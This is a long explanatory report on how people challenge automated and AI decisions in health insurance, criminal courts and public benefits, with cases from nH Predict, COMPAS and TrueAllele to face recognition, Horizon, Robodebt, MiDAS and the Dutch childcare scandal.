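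The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company that built nH Predict. This suggests that the software increased denials, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures in July 2019, so any of these could have caused the increase. The older documents may help separate these causes.

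The court has not yet decided whether the suit can proceed as a class action or whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs want damages for members because, they argue, those members paid more for their plans than the plans were worth. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, under which courts generally do not second-guess prices a company has filed with a regulator. It also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for later steps, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Under the May timetable, the case would be ready for trial in December 2027, but that date may slip.

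### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorization for few services. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Under the trial's design, only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

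Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save it, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. A company with a 10 percent share would earn $100 by refusing a $1,000 injection, whether the injection was useless or badly needed. It would lose that money only if the doctor got the refusal reversed, and doctors and patients appealed just 6.4 percent of refused requests in traditional Medicare in 2022. The quality measures would have to be very good at detecting wrong refusals to offset this incentive.

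Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes the trial's effect on Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma. Every few months he drives two and a half hours each way for an injection in his back. In February he arrived to learn that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The clinic then asked for a third visit, mainly to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. Because Curry got his injection, data on denials and appeals would not include his extra journey or month of pain.

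The government argues that these services are prone to fraud and misuse, and that some can harm patients who do not need them. It has reason for concern, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and an increase in wounds is unlikely to explain that. An earlier prior authorization trial, for routine ambulance journeys, saved about $650 million over four years, according to KFF, and Medicare extended it nationwide. But savings alone cannot show that WISeR works, because refusing necessary injections also saves money.

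WISeR's appeal figures will also need careful reading. In 2022, appeals in traditional Medicare succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, about a third of the rate in Medicare Advantage. One likely reason is that doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, so they can supply missing documents without an appeal. The rate also ranged from 22.2 percent for certain hospital procedures to 63.9 percent for medical equipment.

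### Does a clinician really make the decision?

Several states have responded to AI by requiring a human to make the decision to deny care. Since January 2025, California has required that a physician or another qualified professional decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An insurer there may use AI in its reviews, but the software must consider the patient's own circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas bars companies that review requests for care from using an automated system to make a denial, even partly. In Arizona, a medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

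Even if Wisconsin had passed such a law, it would not have helped Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Federal law also exempts the plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with insurance through their jobs. A similar federal rule for Medicare Advantage requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. UnitedHealth has essentially responded to the lawsuit by saying that it follows this practice.

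A rule about who signs a denial does not guarantee that the signer reads the file. Cigna, another large insurer, is defending a suit over a system called PxDx, which flags claims whose diagnosis does not match the treatment. Cigna has described PxDx as simple code-matching software rather than AI. The plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, Potter reports. If the allegation is true, a physician formally made each denial but had no time to read the medical record. The suit concerns bills for care that patients had already received, so it is not direct evidence about prior authorization.

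Pressure from an employer can matter as much as speed. According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. A coordinator with that target would have a strong reason to send a patient's case to a medical director around the projected day, whatever she thought of the patient's progress. This is more than automation bias, because she could see that the estimate was wrong and still feel unable to ignore it.

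It is harder to establish whether the medical directors then form their own view. UnitedHealth says they receive eight to twelve weeks of training and review each patient individually. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays. If each referred one case a day, every director would have about 12 cases, or 40 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. If each referred four, a director would have 10 minutes per case. The company's brief does not give the number of referrals, the time spent on them, or how often a director approves care that a coordinator could not.

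Such records would be much better evidence than overturn rates. A careful physician may have most of her appealed denials reversed because her files arrive incomplete, while a careless one may have few reversals because her patients seldom appeal. The discovery order goes some way towards direct evidence by requiring UnitedHealth to name the medical directors and coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members, so the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask them how they reached those decisions. A regulator could go further by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials.

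## How can defendants test software used against them?

Americans charged with serious crimes should be among the people best placed to catch an AI error that affects them. A patient who appeals an insurance denial usually has only her doctor to help her, but a defendant has a lawyer, whom the state pays for if he is poor. The prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, it must hand over evidence that favours him. His lawyer can also question the witnesses against him in front of the judge or jury deciding the case.

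These protections work best against human witnesses at a trial. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away she was standing and whether it was dark, but can't question a program, and the officer who ran it may not know how it works. More than nine in ten American convictions also come from guilty pleas rather than trials, and a defendant may have to decide on a plea before his lawyer has seen much of the evidence.

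### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending in which Frohnapfel and colleagues found many conflicting predictions. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The judge relied partly on those ratings when sentencing him to six years in prison.

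Loomis could see the scores but not how Northpointe had calculated them, because the company treated the formula as a trade secret. Citron's *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* summarises his argument that a court should not rely on a score whose accuracy he could not assess or challenge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in July 2016. It reasoned that most of the score came from his criminal record and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that he could check whether those were right.

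That reply deals only with wrong data. Loomis could confirm that the report listed the right number of arrests, but not that this number justified a high score. Even an error in the data may be hard to contest. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes how the parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him a high risk. Rodríguez found that an official had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but he could not show that the mistake mattered because he didn't know how much weight the question carried.

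The Wisconsin court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the score;
- the tool compares the defendant with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin;
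- some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- its users must keep monitoring it and adjusting it as populations change;
- its developers made it to help prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that scores can be wrong, but not whether this one is. Under the limits, the judge does not need the score if the other reasons are enough to justify the sentence, and should not rely on it if they are not. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company behind COMPAS, stresses that the score did not determine the outcome for Loomis because other factors supported it. That may be true, but only the judge could know how much the score influenced him.

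In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argued that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had failed to protect the right to due process. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to consider whether the software's secrecy was constitutional (SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views, and in June 2017 it declined to hear the case.

### Opening the code of a DNA program

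New Jersey's courts have been more willing to let the defence examine the software itself. Corey Pickett was charged with murder, and the main evidence linking him to the crime was a DNA sample containing material from several people. Ordinary methods often cannot separate such a mixture. A program called TrueAllele compares many possible combinations of contributors and estimates how much more probable the mixture would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if a stranger had.

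Good programs can disagree about whether a defendant's DNA is in a sample. In a 2016 New York murder case, TrueAllele did not link the defendant to a sample, but a rival program, STRmix, did. The judge excluded the STRmix result, and the man was acquitted. If the prosecution had used only STRmix, his lawyers might not have known there was anything to dispute.

Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert to read TrueAllele's source code before the judge decided whether to admit the result. The company, Cybergenetics, called the code a trade secret and said that validation studies, which test the program on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known, were a better check. It was willing to let the expert read the code under supervision and take notes by hand. The code had about 170,000 lines, which the company estimated would take one person eight and a half years to read.

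The company's argument for validation is reasonable, because a program's results on known samples reveal more about its accuracy than most readers could learn from its code. But those tests may miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert read the code of a DNA program that New York City's own laboratory had written, and the expert found an undisclosed step that discarded some of the data.

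In February 2021 the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court ruled for Pickett. Crowell's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) quotes the court's reasoning that without the source code, Pickett's right to present a complete defence "may be substantially compromised". The court sent the case back and told the trial judge to order the release of the code and related documents. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) notes that the expert would see the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence. A protective order would bar the expert from sharing it.

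The ruling also set out a procedure for later cases. Whoever wants to keep information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the information, and the judge considers how specific the request is, whether expert testimony supports it, and how much a protective order could protect the company. The EU's Court of Justice wants judges to weigh trade secrets in a similar way, but in New Jersey the defendant's own expert gets to examine the material.

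### A search the defendant may not know about

Loomis and Pickett knew which program to challenge, but a defendant whom the police found through face recognition may not. For example, an officer uploads an image from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces from a database. The officer picks one and shows it to a witness, who agrees that it is the robber. At trial, the prosecution calls the witness and never mentions the search. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* reports a claim that police have been obscuring their use of the technology, which denies defendants the chance to contest it.

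The witness is a weaker check on the software than she seems. If the robber is not in the database, the program still returns the faces that look most like his, so the officer shows the witness an innocent man who resembles the robber more closely than almost anyone else in the state. She may well pick him, and a jury will treat her identification as independent evidence.

Francisco Arteaga's case was similar. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that in November 2019 a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with his pistol. According to the New Jersey Courts' *State of New Jersey vs. Francisco*, a state intelligence centre searched for the gunman's face and found no match. The police then sent their footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a different still image and offered Arteaga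 as a possible match. Two eyewitnesses picked him out from six photographs.

Arteaga asked for thirteen items, including the source code, the system's error rates, any edits to the image, the full list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused. In June 2023 an appeals court reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Mawla (2023), who wrote that the technology was so new that nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga without seeing it. The New Jersey State Bar Foundation quotes his conclusion that a defendant must have "the tools to impeach the State's case". Arteaga won access to all thirteen items but never used them at a trial, because he pleaded guilty after years in jail.

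### What the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed

In June 2026 the state's highest court ruled unanimously in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) on how far other defendants could rely on Arteaga's victory. An informant who had not seen a fatal shooting in Jersey City watched footage recorded two blocks away and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". He gave the police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through face recognition software and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. The informant then confirmed that the man in Miles's police photograph was Fat Daddy. No witness has identified Miles as the gunman.

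Miles asked for the same thirteen items as Arteaga. The prosecution gave him four pages, which seem to come from two searches. In one, the top five results were all pictures of Miles. In the other, he ranked eighth of ten possible matches. No one could have known this from the officer's words, "a positive match." The state police had no record of any search, so it is unclear who ran the searches.

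The prosecution argued that the software was irrelevant because prosecutors would not use the results at trial and the informant's tip would have led to Miles anyway. The court disagreed and ordered the prosecution to identify the software, its version, its operator and its known performance, and to disclose how the police had used it, including the original and edited images. Miles could use this information to question the investigation or to suggest that one of the other people on the lists was the gunman. The court expects that most defendants in face recognition cases will need at least this much for a fair trial.

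But the appeals court reversed the order to produce the source code. The trial judge had copied the list from Arteaga's case without asking whether Miles needed every item. Arteaga had supported his request with a detailed expert statement, whereas Miles's lawyer admitted that he did not know whether the code would help. Miles may ask for the code again once he has the basic information.

| Case | Software | What the court gave the defence | What it left closed |
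|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis, 2016 | Reoffending score | His own answers and scores, with warnings to the judge | The formula |
| Pickett, 2021 | DNA mixtures | Source code and development documents, under a protective order | Nothing, but the expert may not share it |
| Arteaga, 2023 | Face recognition | All thirteen items, including source code | Nothing he had requested |
| Miles, 2026 | Face recognition | Which system the police used, and how | Source code, unless he shows a need for it |

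The compromise seems sensible for face recognition. Any juror can understand a list on which the defendant ranks eighth, while few defence teams could learn much from the code. The police's choices matter as much as the software. Michael King, a biometrics expert who advised the court, explained that police may set a low threshold for similarity so that the list is always full. But a defendant who does need the code must first find an expert to explain why, and a defendant with an overworked public defender may not manage to find one.

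### How people have proved that a match was wrong

By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. The table gives five examples, the last two of which are more recent than that count.

| Person arrested | Place and year | What showed that the match was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | A receipt for a money transfer he had made in another town |
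| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | He held the suspect's picture next to his own face |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller than the suspect, and his phone had been miles away |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, 2025, for a fraud in North Dakota | Bank records placed her in Tennessee |

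None of these people found a fault in the software. They knew where they had been and what they looked like, and they or their lawyers could prove it. The police could have checked most of this before making an arrest. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before anyone compared her bank records with the dates of the fraud.

Someone who was home alone that evening, with no receipt and an ordinary build, has no such proof. If he then accepts a plea bargain, his conviction looks like a success for the software. The count of wrongful arrests is therefore a minimum, and it can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many searches the police run.

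Some places now require disclosure without a court order. Washington State requires agencies to tell a defendant before trial that they used face recognition on him. A Maryland law in force since October 2024 requires prosecutors to name the system and the databases searched, and it bars police from arresting someone based on a match alone. Detroit agreed to similar limits on arrests when it settled with Robert Williams in 2024. A duty to disclose helps only if the prosecutor knows about the search, which is doubtful when the police have no clear record of it, as in Miles's case.

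### Police reports that software drafts

A police report often determines whether prosecutors bring a charge and what plea they offer. Officers in many American departments now let software write the first draft from body camera audio, then edit and sign it. During a test in Heber City, Utah, one such program wrote in a report that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background.

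No officer would sign that, but subtler errors can survive. Suppose a report says that a man refused to open his door after an officer told him about a warrant, when he had actually refused before he was told. The man was there and knows the order of events, but if he says so in court, the jury will have to choose between his memory and a signed report. The officer, who has reread the report to prepare for the trial, may sincerely remember the software's version.

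The first draft could help settle this by showing whether the officer or the software wrote the sentence. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, a leading product from the body camera maker Axon, did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". The recording may still exist, but a defence lawyer would have to know that software wrote the report before she thought to check it against the recording.

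California responded with a law that has applied since January 2026. A report written with AI must include a disclosure that names the program, and the officer must sign the report to confirm that he has reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on. A defence lawyer can then request the draft and the record in discovery. Utah's law, from 2025, requires a disclaimer and a similar certification by the officer, but does not require police to keep the draft. In 2024, the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept AI-written reports.

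California's approach gives the defendant a way to find out how a false line got into the document, which Rebecca Green's urologist could not give her. But the defence still has to do the comparing, and a public defender with a hundred open cases will not do it in most of them.

### When courts assume that the computer was right

The British Post Office prosecutions show what can happen when a defendant has to disprove a computer record without access to the computer, although they did not involve AI. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who managed the branches were personally liable for shortfalls. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, including some brought by other authorities.

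English law once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The repeal was meant to spare prosecutors from having to call an engineer to defend every till receipt and telephone bill. The certificates used to satisfy the old rule had also become a formality.

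A sub-postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. When Seema Misra went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000, her lawyers argued that Horizon might be to blame and asked for data that could prove it. Days before the trial, the Post Office's legal department received a report describing one of the system's faults but did not pass it on. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

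The Post Office also told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems. Like Nijeer Parks, they knew they were innocent, but no receipt could prove that they had not taken money. They needed evidence from each other's cases. More than 550 of them sued together, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others by statute in 2024.

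The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it, and proposed exempting routine material such as text messages and breath tests from the change. This would address the old worry about till receipts. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had earlier suggested a workable middle course. Whoever relies on a system would first have to disclose its known faults and how its operators handle them, and would then have to prove that it was reliable if those records gave grounds for doubt. Disclosure alone might have been enough in Misra's case.

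### The stalled American rule on AI evidence

In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers that advises on the federal rules of evidence has considered requiring parties that offer AI evidence to show that it is reliable. Rule 702 already requires a party to show that its expert witness's methods are reliable. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that this rule may not apply if nobody calls an expert. His example is a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability tests to the system's output.

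The committee published a draft in August 2025 and received mixed comments. In May 2026 it rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, and to require advance notice and, in all but exceptional cases, an expert. The committee suggests in its notes that judges ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have had access to the system. It then decided not to put the new version forward yet and to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

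The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule, arguing that AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony and so should meet the same standard. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others, including the American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, objected that the first draft was too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

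Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Roth seems right, and the redraft makes it harder to offer AI evidence without an expert.

Opponents can also point out that reported cases show little sign of the problem. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched for cases in which someone had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence without experts is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, because the search covered only generative AI,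 and cases that end in guilty pleas seldom produce a ruling on the evidence.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend to AI the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. No rule squarely forbids this testimony today. If AI statements counted as hearsay, judges could exclude it and still admit more trustworthy outputs under existing exceptions. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examining the speaker, but Bellin's proposal would at least keep out statements that nobody can test.

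Neither proposal would have helped most of the defendants described here. Miles's prosecutors do not intend to show the jury the face recognition results, so there would be no AI evidence to exclude. The federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing, where the court considered Loomis's score. State courts try most American crimes under their own rules, although many states copy the federal ones. For these defendants, disclosure before trial matters more than a stricter test at trial.

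### When the judge uses AI

Defendants have a harder time getting disclosure when the judge uses the software, because the judge is usually the person they would ask to end a prosecutor's secrecy. Metikoš's doctoral thesis, *Enabling contestation* (2026), compares how far the EU, Brazil and China entitle people to an explanation of AI that judges use. In an interview with D-ITP, *AI in court* (2026), he describes uses that range from sorting documents to predicting reoffending and drafting judgments. Dutch courts have only tried out drafting, in simple cases, but the Dutch probation service uses profiling extensively.

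Metikoš gives two reasons for letting people challenge such systems. It helps correct errors, and it respects their right to take part in decisions about their lives. The second reason would hold even if the software never made a mistake. Some models are too opaque to explain faithfully, as he had already argued about the GDPR, so he wants courts to consider explanations while a system is still in development and to choose a simpler model if the stakes are high.

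For a risk score, his proposal would answer Loomis's complaint directly. If the model had been simple enough to publish, Loomis could have recalculated his score and argued about the weights. With an AI-drafted judgment, by contrast, the losing party can read the judge's stated reasons and check the sources without knowing how the program works. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings in civil cases after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and other errors. Both judges later said their staff had used AI. The lawyers could find the errors just by looking up the citations, which a party without a lawyer might not have known how to do.

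Judges are the first check on these systems, and Metikoš calls explanation "a final check" for when judges fail. He also asks who has to carry out that final check, since it takes time, knowledge and money. He would rather courts use AI against a large company suspected of fraud than against someone claiming welfare. The company can hire an expert to examine the system in detail, while the claimant may have to rely on whatever the court tells her. Courts under pressure to save money will be tempted to use AI against welfare claimants instead, because small welfare cases are numerous and look routine.

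## How did mass errors in public benefits come to light?

A single welfare case looks routine, but an agency that automates its decisions can repeat one mistake thousands of times, as governments did in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Arkansas. Only the Dutch system included a model that learned from data, while the others applied fixed rules that people had written. Some of the mistakes were simple enough to find with a calculator, yet the agencies kept making them for years.

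### How Robodebt created debts

In 2015 Australia began Robodebt, a scheme meant to recover overpayments from people on welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations to prevent a repeat.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings, a method called *income averaging*.

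Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000. The system averages this over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each, even when she had no job. Someone earning $1,000 would be entitled to only $50, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

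A right to correct her data would not help Mia, because the tax office's figure is accurate. The error is in the inference, which works only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, who advised the commission, wrote in The Conversation that students were especially unlikely to fit that pattern, because the tax year and the academic year do not line up.

In its first letters, the agency told people that their reported income did not match tax records and asked them to explain the difference. It did not tell them that it would average their income if they failed to explain. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme reviewed income going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to find payslips more than five years old.

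Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. By 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, were reaching the same conclusion. The agency accepted their rulings in individual cases without appealing, but kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings on benefits, so other people who received bills could not cite them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite these rulings and several official inquiries.

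Legal aid lawyers eventually took two cases to the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the agency cancelled her debt and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. It also recalculated the debt of the second woman to sue, Deanna Amato, as $1.48. But the government had already taken her tax refund, and in November 2019 it conceded that her original debt was invalid. By then it had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

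The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that Royal Commissioner Holmes was dismayed by the "dishonesty and collusion" that had hidden the scheme's lack of legal basis. She also found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had not effectively hindered the scheme. In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another $475 million after evidence from the inquiry strengthened their claims.

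### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied fixed chains of conditions known as logic trees.

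If an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, MiDAS marked her as having deliberately deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also said she had not meant to give false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

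MiDAS could also spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks and generate an accusation that someone had hidden income in weeks when she had none. This averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in one batch of cases that the state later re-examined, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

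Consultants had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". That reluctance was a form of human oversight. The consultants still wanted an examiner to review each automated recommendation, but an examiner who disagreed with one would have needed a manager's approval. They also suggested telling claimants clearly that answering the questionnaire was mandatory, but the agency's new form did not.

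The notices from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded money without explaining why the agency thought a claimant had acted deliberately. Teddy Broe never saw his, because the agency had sent them to an online account he no longer used, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Grant Bauserman appealed on time, but the state took his tax refund anyway. He sued in September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him void, and then returned his money.

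In February 2016 Michigan's auditor general reported that judges had upheld only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings (FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016)). By then the state's unemployment agency had already switched off automatic fraud findings, in August 2015. Deb Fragel, who helped people with their claims, had been warning the agency about the errors. Lawyers had sued in federal court, with the Sugar Law Center in Detroit among the plaintiffs, and local journalists were reporting on people the agency's computer system had falsely accused.

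Compensation took much longer. The state argued that the workers had sued too late, and that dispute lasted three and a half years (Gorchow, 2019, in *Those Wronged By Unemployment System Get Their Chance*). Under the court's decision, only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 could join the class action (State of Michigan, 2022). In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

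### The cases nobody appealed

Michigan also re-examined the fraud decisions that nobody had appealed, which American health insurers have not done with their denials. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that appeals had settled 4,955 fraud cases, and that in another 62,784 the person had not appealed.

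| Unappealed fraud findings | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the findings that people left unchallenged. If judges rejected 92 percent of the appealed findings, as the audit implies, people appealed about 9 percent of the wrong findings and 2 percent of the right ones. They were between four and five times as likely to appeal a wrong finding. The insurance data lack this ratio. The estimate is rough because the 92 percent includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back. People accused of fraud may also behave differently from patients refused treatment.

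In most of these reversals, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to, but the penalty was wrong because she had not intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some people may have benefited from missing records. The 93 percent figure that critics often quote comes from an early batch of 22,427 cases, reported by the Associated Press (2017).

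The 44 percent figure is more troubling for human oversight. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, but an investigator had already been involved in those 22,589 cases. Staff could make findings by following the same logic trees as the software, and if they applied a bad rule correctly, they would reach the same wrong result.

### All or nothing in the Netherlands

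The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. If childcare cost €12,000 a year and the allowance covered €10,000, the authority demanded the whole €10,000 back from a parent who could document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. The rule was wrong, and it could ruin someone whose data were entirely correct.

From 2013 the authority also used a model trained on past cases to predict which applications were likely to contain errors. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high. The parents often did not learn what they had supposedly done wrong or which document was missing. Some obtained their files, but officials had blacked out much of the text.

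In the best-known case, the authority stopped the allowances of more than 200 families in 2014, all of whom used the same childminding agency. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing for an explanation. In 2017 the national ombudsman found that the authority had treated the families unfairly and recommended compensation. One of the authority's own legal advisers reached a similar conclusion, but the authority did not pay. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament then spent two years extracting documents.

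Appeals made matters worse, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and its judgments gave the authority reason to believe it was acting correctly. In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") criticised the courts and parliament as well as the authority, and the government resigned a month later.

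### Home care by formula in Arkansas

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help disabled people needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgment with a formula that sorted people into groups based on an assessment and gave each group a number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain why.

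Seven recipients sued in January 2017, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. They said the change had cut their hours by 43 percent on average (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). The state supreme court let them sue without first completing the department's appeals process. Their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas established that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and left out problems related to diabetes. A recipient could hardly have found either error, because she saw only her total hours.

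Yet the recipients won on a different point. In May 2018 a judge barred the formula, which covered about 8,000 people, because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it (Associated Press, 2018). A state can fix that by giving better notice, and legislators later approved new rules for the same formula, although the subcommittee's chairman said it was "not the system we want" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The state replaced the formula in 2019.

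### Why winning an appeal changed so little

| System | Time before it stopped | Individual appeals | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | More than four years | Often succeeded, with no wider effect | Test cases by legal aid lawyers |
| MiDAS fraud findings | 22 months | Usually succeeded, but few people appealed | The agency, under pressure from lawsuits and the press |
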